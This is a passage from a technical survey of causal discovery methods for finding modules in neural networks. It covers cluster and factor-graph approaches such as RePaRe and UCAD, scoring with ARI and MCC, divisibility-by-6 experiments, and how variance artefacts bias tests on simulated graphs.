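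The groups depend on the choice of experiments. An experiment on A alone would put all four variables in one group, while experiments on all four would put each variable in its own group. The method also ignores what the variables affect, so its groups may not be modules with shared causes and effects. In the earlier test case of two neurons with a shared input and separate outputs, an experiment on the input alone would put all five variables in one group.

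Madaleno and colleagues prove that the data determine the groups and the arrows between them under three assumptions. The Markov condition must hold between groups, with and without interventions. Faithfulness must hold between groups, but it can fail inside them. Each intervention must change the distribution of every variable downstream of its target, an assumption that redundant components can break. The result does not require knowing which variables each intervention targeted.

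Their algorithm, RePaRe (for recursive partition refinement), works from the top down:

1. For every variable and every intervention, test whether the variable's average changed.
2. Put all the variables in one group.
3. Split a group if its members responded to different interventions.
4. Test for an arrow between the two new groups, and for arrows between them and the old group's neighbours. Each test uses regression to remove the influence of other groups that come earlier, then uses canonical correlation to look for any remaining dependence.
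5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the members of each group all responded to the same interventions.

Step 1 takes little compute even with many variables. The slower tests in step 4 compare groups, so the number of tests depends on the number of groups, not the number of variables.

### Scoring the groups

The Rand index measures how well the learned groups match the true ones. It is the share of all pairs of variables on which the two groupings agree, either by putting the pair together or by keeping it apart. Since some agreement happens by chance, Madaleno and colleagues use the adjusted Rand index (ARI):

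ARI = (R − E) / (1 − E)

where R is the Rand index and E is its average over random groupings with the same group sizes. A perfect match scores 1, and chance agreement scores 0 on average. If the true groups are {A, B} and {C, D}, the scores are:

| Learned groups | Rand index | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B}, {C, D} | 1 | 1 |
| {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | 0.67 | 0 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 0.33 | 0 |
| {A, C}, {B, D} | 0.33 | −0.5 |

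Leaving every variable on its own gets a Rand index of 0.67 without finding any structure, and the ARI corrects for this.

In simulations with 10 variables, RePaRe's ARI rose towards 1 as the data increased. Larger systems, with up to 200 variables, needed more data, and those with more than 50 needed over 10,000 samples per experiment.

Madaleno and colleagues also tested RePaRe on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a light source, polarising filters and sensors whose causal links are known. With 20 variables and five interventions, RePaRe reached an ARI of 1. It found 80% of the arrows between groups, with no false ones, in 0.13 seconds. When they pooled the five interventions into two types, the ARI fell to 0.93 and RePaRe found only half of the arrows.

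An ARI of 1 here means that RePaRe correctly sorted the variables by which interventions reach them, not that each group has a function. One group consists of six variables that do not affect one another and are together only because none of the five interventions reached them.

In the simulations, Madaleno and colleagues score the learned arrows against the true graph after merging its variables into the learned groups. A method can therefore score well on arrows even if its groups are wrong.

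### Two ways to admit cycles

RePaRe cannot return a module with neurons in layers 1 and 3 if another module acts between them. Yvernes and colleagues allow such modules by permitting cycles in the cluster graph, as long as the graph over single variables has none. The only condition on the cluster graph is that no cycle consists entirely of clusters with one member.

A cluster graph can leave the order of individual neurons ambiguous. If one module contains neurons a and c, another contains only b, and the cluster graph has arrows both ways, the order could be a → b → c or c → b → a. Yvernes and colleagues extend Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from recordings, to graphs like this. Each of their rules applies only if it holds for every variable-level graph that fits the cluster graph. In a neural network, layer order would rule out many of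 these graphs, which might allow more conclusions than the general rules do. But someone has to supply the groups and the arrows, because the rules are not a method for learning them from data.

*Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (Madaleno, Pereira and Markham, 2026) handles cycles between single variables by putting every loop inside a group. For example, if X₁ feeds a loop X₂ → X₃ → X₄ → X₂, and X₂ also feeds X₅, the groups are {X₁}, {X₂, X₃, X₄} and {X₅}, connected in a chain. Reversing the loop and adjusting the weights can produce identical data, so recordings can't show which way the loop runs. But recordings do determine the groups and the arrows between them if effects are linear, no common cause is unmeasured, and the noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian (one may be Gaussian).

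In simulations with up to 100 variables, this method recovered the groups almost perfectly from 100,000 samples in about ten seconds. However, it would find no modules in a feedforward network, because without loops each component would be in its own group. Recurrent networks have loops, but their units usually affect each other nonlinearly, and the units have no independent noise.

### Learning groups and arrows together

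Rajpal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Causal Structure and Cluster Discovery Using Variational Inference*, look for the groups and arrows that best explain a set of recordings, without interventions. For a grouping C and a set of arrows E, the probability of one recording X is

p(X | C, E) = ∏ᵢ N(Xᵢ; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the activity of group i and N is a Gaussian distribution. The mean μᵢ is a prediction from the parent groups, made by a linear formula or a neural network. The covariance Σᵢ lets the noise be correlated within a group, but not between groups.

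Fit alone cannot select the groups. In the linear case, merging two groups never worsens the best possible fit, provided the merge creates no cycle, because a merged group allows any correlation between its members. A single group containing every component therefore fits at least as well as the true groups. To favour simpler explanations, Rajpal and colleagues average over all possible parameter values in the linear version, which penalises unnecessary parameters much as the BIC does. Both versions also penalise each arrow.

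There are kᵈ ways to assign d variables to k groups. Rajpal and colleagues put the groups in a fixed order and allow arrows only from earlier to later groups, which leaves 2 to the power k(k − 1)/2 possible sets of arrows. For seven variables and three groups, this gives 2,187 × 8 = 17,496 combinations, few enough to check one by one. For the 384 heads of GPT-2 medium and 20 groups, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰ assignments before counting arrows.

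Variational inference avoids checking every combination. In its simplest form here, it keeps a probability for each variable being in each group and a probability for each arrow. It samples groupings and graphs from these probabilities, scores them, and adjusts the probabilities to favour the ones that score well. The resulting distribution over groupings and graphs can show where the data leave uncertainty. Rajpal and colleagues also tried versions in which the choices of groups and arrows depend on one another.

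The paper tests the method on simulated chains, forks and colliders of three groups, with 4 or 7 variables in total, and on two real datasets with 8 and 11 variables. It scores the groups with the unadjusted Rand index, which makes some of the results look better than they are.

In the nonlinear fork with four variables, several versions recovered the arrows between variables perfectly but had a Rand index of only 0.67. Merging the effects of the fork could produce these scores. Suppose A affects the group {B, C} and the separate group {D}. Merging B, C and D lowers the Rand index to 0.67, but the arrows between variables stay correct because A still has an arrow to each of the other three. The arrow penalty may make this mistake more likely, because one arrow to a merged group is penalized less than two arrows to separate groups.

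The larger real dataset contains the same 11 proteins and phospholipids that Zheng and colleagues used to test NOTEARS. Rajpal and colleagues treated three of the molecules as one true group and the other eight as another, with no arrow between the groups. Two versions of the method made no errors on arrows and had a Rand index of 0.56. Putting all 11 molecules in one group would give the same scores, with an ARI of 0. The best version reached a Rand index of 0.80.

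The other dataset has temperatures from four places in the tropical Pacific and four in British Columbia, over 73 years. Two versions that use a neural network separated the regions perfectly and almost always found the arrow from the Pacific to British Columbia. This is the most convincing result, though there are only two groups to find.

The results also depend on where the search starts. In the linear fork with four variables, one version's main result was a Rand index of 0.99, but its average over ten random starts was 0.70. For the climate data, the same version's main result was 1.0 and its average was 0.51.

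### Applying these methods to a trained network

The papers that introduced these methods include no tests on the hidden components of a trained network. The size of such a network and the exact relationships between its components would cause problems for the methods.

RePaRe would probably find groups of layers instead of modules. In a transformer, changing one head usually has at least a slight effect on every head in later layers, and with enough recordings the tests would detect it. Suppose researchers intervene on one head in layer 5 and one in layer 10. The other heads would form three groups: those in layers 1 to 5, which neither intervention affects; those in layers 6 to 10, which only the first affects; and those from layer 11 on, which both affect. Intervening on every head would put each head in its own group.

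Researchers could ignore effects below some threshold, but then an intervention might seem to have no effect on one head and still affect another head downstream of it. The set of interventions that affect a group would no longer always grow along an arrow, so the groups could form cycles.

The number of variables is a bigger obstacle for joint inference. Rajpal and colleagues leave high-dimensional data to future work, and even with only four variables their method gives different answers from different starting points. Direct tests can handle more variables, but they need many more recordings than a group has members. Otherwise canonical correlation can find a strong relationship between two unrelated groups by chance.

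Grouping helps with exact copies only if they are in the same group. If X and Y = 2X are in different modules, a group-level version of PC can delete the arrows from both modules to a module containing Z, just as it can with single components.

Exact relationships also create a problem for a Gaussian likelihood. If one group predicts another perfectly, the noise variance can shrink towards zero and the likelihood then grows without limit, so one exact relationship could outweigh all the other evidence about the graph. The prior in the linear version of Rajpal and colleagues' method keeps the score finite, but it doesn't determine whether Z depends on X or Y. Resampling interventions like those of Saulus and colleagues would help here too.

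All of these methods put each component in exactly one group. If a neuron belongs to several modules, they would have to leave it out of all but one of them or merge the modules. More recordings and better experiments would not remove this limitation.

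## Modules as hidden factors that carry influence

Factor graphs allow a component to belong to several modules. *Large-Scale Differentiable Causal Discovery of Factor Graphs* introduced them for genes, many of which share causes and effects. If 100 neurons all affect the same 100 later neurons, an ordinary causal graph needs 10,000 arrows. If all the influence passes through one hidden factor, 200 arrows are enough, 100 into the factor and 100 out of it.

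Each factor defines a module, which consists of the components that feed the factor and the components it drives. If a component that factor Z1 drives also feeds factor Z3, there is an arrow from Z1 to Z3. A factor graph therefore describes both the modules and how they affect one another.

### Finding factors in a causal graph

Take six neurons and two factors. X1 and X2 feed Z1, which drives X4 and X5. X2 and X3 feed Z2, which drives X5 and X6. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever the neuron in the row affects the neuron in the column:

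| | X4 | X5 | X6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The full matrix has six rows and six columns, but all its other entries are 0.

A splits into two smaller matrices. Q has a 1 where a neuron feeds a factor, and R has a 1 where a factor drives a neuron:

| Neuron | Q: feeds Z1 | Q: feeds Z2 | R: driven by Z1 | R: driven by Z2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
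| X2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An entry of A is 1 if at least one factor connects the two neurons:

A = Q ◇ Rᵀ, where A[i, j] = 1 if Q[i, k] = 1 and R[j, k] = 1 for some factor k

The Boolean rank of A is the smallest number of factors that can reproduce it. Here the rank is 2, because a single factor would also connect X1 to X6.

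To find modules, we have to recover Q and R from A. Saulus and colleagues show that this is possible using minimal rows and columns. A row is minimal if it contains at least one 1 and no other nonzero row has only some of its 1s. Minimal columns are defined the same way.

1. Find the minimal rows. X1 affects X4 and X5, and X3 affects X5 and X6. The row for X2 contains both of these patterns, so it is not minimal. Each minimal row lists the neurons that one factor drives.
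2. Find the minimal columns. X4 has the parents X1 and X2, and X6 has the parents X2 and X3. The column for X5 contains both patterns, so it is not minimal. Each minimal column lists the neurons that feed one factor.
3. Match the rows with the columns. X1 affects X4 but not X6, so its row belongs with the column for X4. This gives {X1, X2} → Z1 → {X4, X5}. The remaining row and column give {X2, X3} → Z2 → {X5, X6}.

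X2 and X5 belong to both modules.

### Anchors

The procedure works because both factors have anchors. An in-anchor feeds only one factor, as X1 does for Z1 and X3 does for Z2. An out-anchor receives influence from only one factor, as X4 does from Z1 and X6 does from Z2. Saulus and colleagues prove that if every factor has at least one anchor of each kind, A has only one such factorisation, up to relabelling the factors. The procedure doesn't require knowing in advance which components are anchors.

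Deleting the arrow from X2 to X5 shows what goes wrong without anchors. The three rows become {X4, X5}, {X4, X6} and {X5, X6}. Two factors can no longer reproduce the graph, and three factors can do so in at least two ways:

- one factor for each earlier neuron: X1 → {X4, X5}, X2 → {X4, X6} and X3 → {X5, X6}
- one factor for each later neuron: {X1, X2} → X4, {X1, X3} → X5 and {X2, X3} → X6

Both versions give the same arrows between neurons, and with flexible enough functions both can fit any recordings equally well. But X1 and X2 share a module only in the second version. The first version has no out-anchors and the second has no in-anchors. Saulus and colleagues use the same pattern to show that some graphs have no anchored factorisation. A method that requires anchors would get at least one arrow wrong here.

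However, limiting the number of factors can prevent errors. In the example, if the arrow from X2 to X5 exists but a test misses it, the rank rises from 2 to 3, so a method limited to two factors would reject the faulty graph. The 2022 work on factor graphs proves that adding or removing one random arrow in a large random factor graph almost always raises the rank.

Factors also help determine the directions of arrows, because neurons that feed a factor form colliders at every neuron it drives. Saulus and colleagues state that independences determine the whole graph if every factor has at least two parents, but there are exceptions. Suppose V1 and V2 feed a factor that drives V3 and V4, while V2 and V3 feed another that drives V4 and V5. Reversing the arrow V3 → V4 changes none of the independences. This hardly matters in a feedforward network, because the order of computation already fixes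 the directions.

A bigger question is whether trained networks have anchors. Saulus and colleagues argue that some neurons in a large network probably contribute to only one high-level concept, even if most contribute to many. This is a weaker assumption than assuming separate groups, which would make every component an anchor. But in a fully connected network, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, so a neuron can be an anchor for a smaller module only if weak connections are treated as absent.

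Factoring only the wiring diagram would return the layers. In a network with three fully connected hidden layers, the wiring between hidden neurons has a Boolean rank of 2, with one factor between layers 1 and 2 and another between layers 2 and 3. Every neuron would be an anchor. To find modules smaller than a layer, a method has to use the network's activity and limit how much each factor can carry, for example to a single number.

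### Factors as a causal abstraction

A causal abstraction is a smaller causal model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a larger one. It requires two maps. The state map calculates the values of the factors from the activity of the components. The intervention map translates each intervention on components into a change to the factor model. The abstraction is exact if we get the same factor values in both of these ways:

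- intervene on the components, let the network run, and apply the state map
- translate the intervention and run the factor model

For example, let Z1 = X1 + X2 and Z2 = X2 + X3, and let X4 = Z1 and X5 = Z1 + Z2. Suppose X4 and X5 feed a third factor, Z3 = X4 + X5. In the factor model, Z3 = 2Z1 + Z2. If X1, X2 and X3 are 1, 2 and 3, then Z1 is 3, Z2 is 5 and Z3 is 11.

If we now set X4 to 0, Z3 becomes 0 + 8 = 8 in the network. The intervention map translates this change into "calculate Z3 as Z1 + Z2", which also gives 8. Intervening on one neuron usually changes how a factor responds to other factors, as it does here, rather than setting the factor to a constant.

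Saulus and colleagues prove that if influence between components passes through noiseless factors, the factor model is a causal abstraction for any interventions that set components to constants, whatever the distribution of inputs. The theorem does not establish whether a trained network has such factors.

Researchers who start from a guessed high-level model usually learn a state map to fit it, then check whether the map has the properties of an abstraction, as *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) describes. This check means little if the map can be arbitrarily complex. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm. They found maps with 100% accuracy even for language models with random weights, on the task of identifying which person in a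 sentence received something. This means that the network's output matched the algorithm's prediction in every patching experiment.

Saulus and colleagues restrict their maps by allowing only a few factors, limiting the number of arrows, and using linear functions or small neural networks. These restrictions should make a meaningless match harder to find. Applying their method to untrained networks would show how much harder, but they do not report such a test.

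### Abstractions of linear models

Modules can overlap here only because Saulus and colleagues do not require every intervention on a factor to make sense. Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024), in *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, do require this, for linear models and linear state maps. They prove that, under this requirement, no component can help determine more than one abstract variable.

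In the example, we can set Z1 to 3 with X1 = 3 and X2 = 0, or with X1 = 1 and X2 = 2. These count as the same intervention on Z1, but they give different values of Z2 because Z2 also depends on X2.

Arrows between groups also have a stricter meaning than in a cluster graph. Massidda and colleagues show that in a linear abstraction, an arrow from one variable to another requires every component that determines the first to affect the second's components by a route that avoids all other components with a role in the abstraction. In the chain X1 → X2 → X3, for instance, a variable Y1 = X1 + X2 cannot have an arrow to Y2 = X3, because changing X1 while holding X2 fixed would change Y1 but not X3.

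The Abs-LiNGAM method learns the state map by linear regression and uses it to calculate the abstract variables for a larger dataset. It then learns the causal graph among these variables and uses that graph to rule out arrows between components. In simulations, it was faster than searching for the component graph directly and about as accurate, once it had nearly as many paired samples as components.

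A paired sample records the components and the abstract variables together. For a neural network, collecting such samples would require already having a way to measure what each module represents. Saulus and colleagues want to find the modules from the components alone.

### Learning factors from activity

Their method, UCAD (unsupervised causal abstraction discovery), extends the algorithm from the 2022 work on factor graphs, DCD-FG. It keeps three probabilities for each pair of a component and a factor: that the component feeds the factor, that the factor drives the component, and that they have no connection. UCAD then repeats these steps:

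1. Sample a factor graph from the probabilities.
2. Calculate each factor from the components that feed it.
3. Predict each component from the factors that drive it, assuming Gaussian noise.
4. Adjust the functions and probabilities to make the recorded activity more likely, and penalise any constraint that the graph breaks.

The objective is

S = average of Σ log p(X | parents of X in the sampled graph)

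The sum covers every component except those set by an intervention in that recording. At the end, UCAD assigns each pair its most probable connection.

One constraint requires anchors. For in-anchors, each factor k must satisfy

Σᵢ Q[i, k] · Π (1 − Q[i, l]) ≥ 0.99

where the product runs over all other factors l. During training, the entries of Q are probabilities. A neuron that feeds Z1 with probability 0.9 and Z2 with probability 0.2 contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the total for Z1. A matching constraint on R requires out-anchors.

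Another constraint keeps the graph acyclic. In a layered network, it takes the form

Σₖ Σ q[k, p] · r[k, c] = 0, summed over all layers with p ≥ c

Here q[k, p] is the total weight of the arrows from layer p to factor k, and r[k, c] is the total weight of the arrows from factor k to layer c. No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every component that feeds a factor comes before every component the factor drives. A factor can take input from several layers and drive several later ones. But if influence passes from layer 1 to layer 2 and then to layer 3, you need more than one factor to represent both steps.

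A third constraint limits the number of arrows to 20% of the number of component–factor pairs.

Saulus and colleagues also link the objective to causal abstraction. If the learned functions have limited slopes, a better score lowers the upper bound on the average error in the factors after an intervention. The bound can still be high, because it grows with the steepness of the functions and the length of the chains of factors.

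Factors also make large graphs manageable. A factor graph has a cycle exactly when the graph between its factors does, so for 1,000 components and 20 factors, an algorithm can check for cycles in a 20 × 20 matrix instead of a 1,000 × 1,000 one. DCD-FG learned a graph of this size from melanoma cells in which biologists had intervened on 249 genes. On average, each factor had arrows from 194 genes and to 116 genes. These roughly 6,200 arrows represent 196,303 arrows between genes.

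Nobody knows the correct graph for these cells, so the test was to predict the effects of interventions left out of training. DCD-FG predicted them better than NOTEARS and its variants. It also placed the interferon receptors upstream of interferon signalling, as biologists expect, though it put two related genes, CDK4 and CDK6, in different pathways.

### How well UCAD recovers known factors

Saulus and colleagues first tested UCAD on simulated graphs with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors. They scored it by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces to work by Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. The MCC is the highest average absolute correlation that can be achieved by pairing each learned factor with a different true factor.

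Suppose the learned factor L1 has a correlation of 0.9 with Z1 and 0.3 with Z2, and L2 has correlations of 0.6 and 0.5, respectively. Pairing L1 with Z1 and L2 with Z2 gives an average of 0.7. The other pairing gives 0.45, so the MCC is the higher average, 0.7.

The MCC ignores scale and sign because the data cannot determine them. For example, Saulus and colleagues show that if a factor is a linear function of its inputs, an out-anchor determines the factor's values only up to a constant multiplier and a shift. If all the functions are nonlinear, a curved transformation of the factor can fit equally well, so the ordinary MCC may be low for a correct answer.

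| Functions in the simulation | Settings | Average MCC |
|---|---|---|
| All linear | 5 | 0.86 |
| Linear into factors, nonlinear out of them | 2 | 0.81 |
| Nonlinear into factors, linear out of them | 6 | 0.82 |
| All nonlinear | 2 | 0.63 |

The average MCC over the 13 settings with at least one linear step is 0.83. A perfect method could score 1, but a method that doesn't separate the factors at all can still score far above 0. If two true factors are uncorrelated and both learned factors are their average, the MCC is 0.71. If the true factors have a correlation of 0.9, it rises to 0.97. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) show more generally in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that the MCC for mixed factors approaches 1 as the true factors become more correlated. Factors that influence one another, as they do in a causal graph, will often be correlated.

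For the six settings in the third row of the table, Saulus and colleagues provide a baseline by randomly rotating the factors, which mixes them without losing information. Rotating the true factors gave MCCs of 0.64 to 0.70, and rotating the learned ones gave 0.58 to 0.65. UCAD averaged 0.82, a little over two fifths of the way from the rotated true factors, at about 0.68, to a perfect score. In the worst of these settings, UCAD scored 0.73 and the rotated true factors scored 0.68, a difference smaller than the variation between graphs.

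Another measure confirms that mixing is a problem. In the linear settings with 16 variables, the learned factors together explained all the variance in the true ones, but the MCC was only 0.87 or 0.88, so UCAD had captured all the information but divided it incorrectly between the factors.

Adding interventions to UCAD's training data made little difference in the one setting that included this comparison, which had 64 variables, six factors and linear functions. UCAD scored 0.83 when trained on recordings alone and 0.81 when the data included interventions.

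These simulations suit the method, since every graph had anchors and UCAD had the correct number of factors. The scores also measure only the values of the factors, not how often UCAD found the right arrows between components and factors, or among the factors themselves.

### Networks trained on divisibility by 6

Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. Each network had 96 hidden neurons in three layers of 32 and reached almost perfect accuracy. A person would probably check whether the last digit is even and whether the sum of the digits is divisible by 3. If the networks do something similar, UCAD might find factors for these two checks.

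They used interventions to collect part of the training data. They set each of the 96 neurons in turn to values drawn from its normal activity, on 500 inputs per neuron, and recorded the effects on later neurons. This gave 48,000 recordings, which they combined with 200,000 from ordinary runs.

They compared the learned factors with four concepts they expected to find and three controls they did not. Their main score, the MCC, uses the randomized dependence coefficient (RDC) instead of ordinary correlation so that it also detects any nonlinear relationships. The MCC was 0.72 for the expected concepts and 0.07 for the controls, compared with 0.41 and 0.03 using ordinary correlation. The table gives the score of the best-matching factor for each concept, averaged over the five networks.

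| Concept | Expected? | Correlation | RDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | yes | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | yes | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | yes | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 | no | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 | no | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 | no | 0.01 | 0.03 |

UCAD clearly recovered only divisibility by 2. This is the easiest concept to compute, since it depends only on the last digit and a single first-layer neuron could detect it. The sum of the digits scored about the same as divisibility by 5, which was supposed to be irrelevant.

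The result for divisibility by 6 may largely come from divisibility by 2. Every multiple of 6 is even, so the two concepts have a correlation of 0.45. A factor that has a correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, and no other connection to the task, would have a correlation of about 0.36 with divisibility by 6, close to the observed 0.37. The RDC is 0.55, however, so the factor may have some further connection to divisibility by 6, since even a perfect factor for divisibility by 2 would reach only about 0.45. This overlap doesn't raise the values for the controls, because divisibility by 5, 7 or 11 is unrelated to divisibility by 2 or 3.

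The overall score of 0.72 is also hard to reconcile with the table. The four RDC values for expected concepts add up to 1.90, so an average over three different concepts could be at most 0.63. An average over two could reach 0.72. Saulus and colleagues describe the model as having three factors, but they tried both two and three, so some of the selected models may have had only two.

Either way, they supplied the possible numbers of factors. If a network's causal graph were known exactly and had anchors, its Boolean rank would equal the number of factors. UCAD has to learn the graph and the factors together, and Saulus and colleagues leave the effects of choosing the wrong number of factors to future work. With three factors, the limit on arrows allows about 57 between factors and neurons, so around 40 of the 96 neurons would belong to no module.

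Every factor must drive at least one later hidden neuron, and the analysis leaves out the output, so no factor can read from the third layer. If a network tests for divisibility by 3 only in that layer, UCAD cannot find a factor for that test.

A low score for the other concepts does not prove that UCAD failed. The expected concepts are guesses based on how people check divisibility, and Saulus and colleagues point out that the networks may use a different method, perhaps one that works only below one million. The right number of concepts is also unclear. Divisibility by 2 and by 3 together determine divisibility by 6, so a model with factors for only the first two would lose no information about the third. As Joshi and colleagues explain, current scores cannot show whether a factor is missing because it is redundant or by mistake.

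When the true factors are unknown, researchers can also compute the MCC between the factors learned from two random starting points. A high score would show that the result does not depend on the starting point, but it would not prove that the factors are correct. Saulus and colleagues do not report this score for the divisibility networks.

They also did not try to steer the networks by changing a factor, which would be a more direct test. In-anchors would be useful for this, because changing them directly affects only one factor. Suppose researchers give a network the number 9 and adjust the in-anchors of the "divisible by 2" factor until the factor has its usual value for even numbers. If the network combines this factor with a test for divisibility by 3, its answer should change from no to yes. The same change should have no effect on its answer for 7.

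## How methods are tested on simulated graphs

With the divisibility networks, nobody can tell whether UCAD missed a concept or the networks never used it. Simulated data remove this doubt because researchers write the equations that generate the data. They therefore know every arrow and module and can check a method's output against them.

### The steps of a simulation test

Most tests follow the same steps, shown here with the choices that Saulus and colleagues made for UCAD:

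1. Draw a random graph. They connected variables and factors at random, with a probability of 0.1 for each edge, and drew again if any factor lacked an anchor of either kind.
2. Choose the functions. These were either linear, with random weights between 0.25 and 1 in size, or small neural networks with random weights.
3. Choose the noise. In some settings each variable had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, and in others there was none.
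4. Generate the data. Each dataset had 10,000 samples, usually a mixture of ordinary runs and interventions on one to three variables at a time.
5. Run the method and compare its answer with the planted one.
6. Repeat with new graphs. They used five per setting.

To test a method that learns separate groups, researchers build groups instead of factors into the simulated graph. They must also decide how the members of a group affect one another, because a method that handles loops inside a group may fail when there are hidden common causes.

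### Edge scores and module scores

A method can identify nearly all the arrows in a graph correctly and still get the modules wrong. Suppose a network has six earlier neurons, X1 to X6, and four later ones, Y1 to Y4. X1 to X5 each feed all four later neurons, and X6 feeds only Y1 and Y2, which makes 22 arrows. Grouping the later neurons by their parents gives the modules {Y1, Y2} and {Y3, Y4}.

One method finds 21 of the 22 arrows but reports X6 → Y3 in place of X6 → Y2. Its SHD is only 2, while a graph with no arrows would score 22. But the wrong arrow makes Y1 and Y3 appear to have the same parents, so the learned modules are {Y1, Y3} and {Y2, Y4}. Their adjusted Rand index is −0.5, which is worse than chance.

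Another method reports only two arrows, X6 → Y1 and X6 → Y2. It misses the other 20, but those follow the same pattern for all four later neurons, so the method still recovers the modules perfectly.

| Learned graph | True arrows found | SHD | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arrow misplaced | 21 of 22 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Only the arrows from X6 | 2 of 22 | 20 | 1 |

Averaging the two scores would hide both failures. The second graph would also mislead anyone planning an experiment, because it predicts that ablating X1 to X5 has no effect on either module. Researchers therefore need separate scores for the modules and the arrows between them.

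The structural intervention distance (SID), which counts the cause-and-effect pairs that a graph predicts wrongly, doesn't solve this problem. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald point out in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) that the causal order alone is enough to estimate the effects of interventions, given enough data. In a feedforward network, a graph with every arrow the layer order allows would therefore have a perfect SID of 0 but contain no information about modules.

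### When variance reveals the causal order

Simulated data can also contain accidental clues to the answer. In a linear simulation, the data come from

X = (I − Wᵀ)⁻¹N

where W holds the weights, N holds each variable's own noise and I is the identity matrix. For the chain A → B → C with weights of 1, this gives

A = N_A, B = N_A + N_B, C = N_A + N_B + N_C

Each variable contains all the noise from further up the chain. If every noise term has variance 1, the variances of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order. Regressing each variable on those before it then recovers the whole graph, without any causal discovery algorithm.

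Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald showed that variance also tends to increase along the causal order in common simulations. They defined varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. The chain has a varsortability of 1, and a value of 0.5 means that variance gives no information about the order. In their simulations, which copied the usual settings with 10 to 50 variables, varsortability averaged above 0.94.

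The usual choice of weights explains much of this. Researchers often draw the size of each weight uniformly between 0.5 and 2 and choose its sign at random, so about two thirds of the weights are larger than 1 in size. If A feeds B with a weight that large and the two have no other connection, B always has the higher variance. B often has the higher variance even with a smaller weight, because it adds its own noise and the influence of its other parents.

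Reisach and colleagues built a baseline called sortnregress, which sorts variables by variance and then applies regression. On raw data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. When they standardised the data by rescaling every variable to a variance of 1, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise became far less accurate, and sortnregress did no better than a random order followed by regression.

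The chain shows why. The table gives the lowest squared error that NOTEARS can reach for each of the three equivalent graphs, ignoring the sparsity penalty:

| Graph | Raw data | Standardised data |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 1.50 | 0.92 |
| A ← B → C | 1.75 | 0.92 |
| A ← B ← C | 2.08 | 0.92 |

NOTEARS prefers the true chain only on raw data. On standardised data, the three graphs tie, as equivalent graphs should.

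In real data, the scale of a variable often depends on the choice of units, and the scale of a neuron can be just as arbitrary. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply such a neuron's incoming weights and offset by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the neuron's variance is 100 times larger.

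The PC algorithm and the usual form of greedy equivalence search should be unaffected, because their tests or scores do not depend on scale. The problem remains in nonlinear simulations. Reisach and colleagues sorted variables by variance in one kind of nonlinear simulation and drew every arrow from lower to higher variance. For sparse random graphs, this gave a mean SID of 7.7, compared with 27.9 for a random order.

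They also measured varsortability in the protein data on which Zheng and colleagues had tested NOTEARS. It was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and no method was consistently best. A high score on raw simulated data is therefore weak evidence of how a method would do on data like these.

### Clues that survive standardising

Standardising removes the differences in variance but leaves some traces of the causal order. In the chain, the correlation is 0.71 between A and B and 0.82 between B and C. The correlations rise along the chain because each variable inherits more variance from its parent while its own noise stays the same size. A rule that chooses the direction of rising correlation would be right here, and Reisach and colleagues found that it beats chance on simulated chains in general.

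Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, extended this to arbitrary graphs. They started from the share of a variable's variance that its parents explain, which also tends to rise along the causal order. Calculating it requires knowing the parents, so they used the share that all the other variables together explain, R², as a substitute. For the chain, the values are:

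| Quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Variance after standardising | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share explained by parents | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Share explained by all other variables (R²) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Rescaling a variable does not change its R². Sorting by R² gives the order A, C, B, which is right for two of the three pairs. B comes last because it has a neighbour on each side to help predict it. In larger random graphs, R² followed the causal order closely under common settings, and a baseline that sorts by R² matched or beat established algorithms on common tests.

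One proposed remedy is to shrink the weights while building the simulation. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald discuss a scheme that divides each variable's incoming weights by the square root of one plus the sum of their squares. In the chain, both weights fall from 1 to 0.71. The variances become 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the correlations become 0.58 and 0.65, so both clues remain but are weaker.

A stronger remedy is to rescale each variable to a variance of 1 before using it to calculate the next. Both correlations in the chain are then 0.71, and A and C have the same R², so a method can't use either clue to tell which end comes first.

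Standardising afterwards also changes the noise variances in the chain from 1, 1 and 1 to 1, 0.5 and 0.33, which violates the assumption of any method that requires equal noise variances. For a fair test, researchers can report results on both raw and standardised data, give the varsortability, and include the sorting baselines. In 2023, it was still an open question whether real data show the same rise in R².

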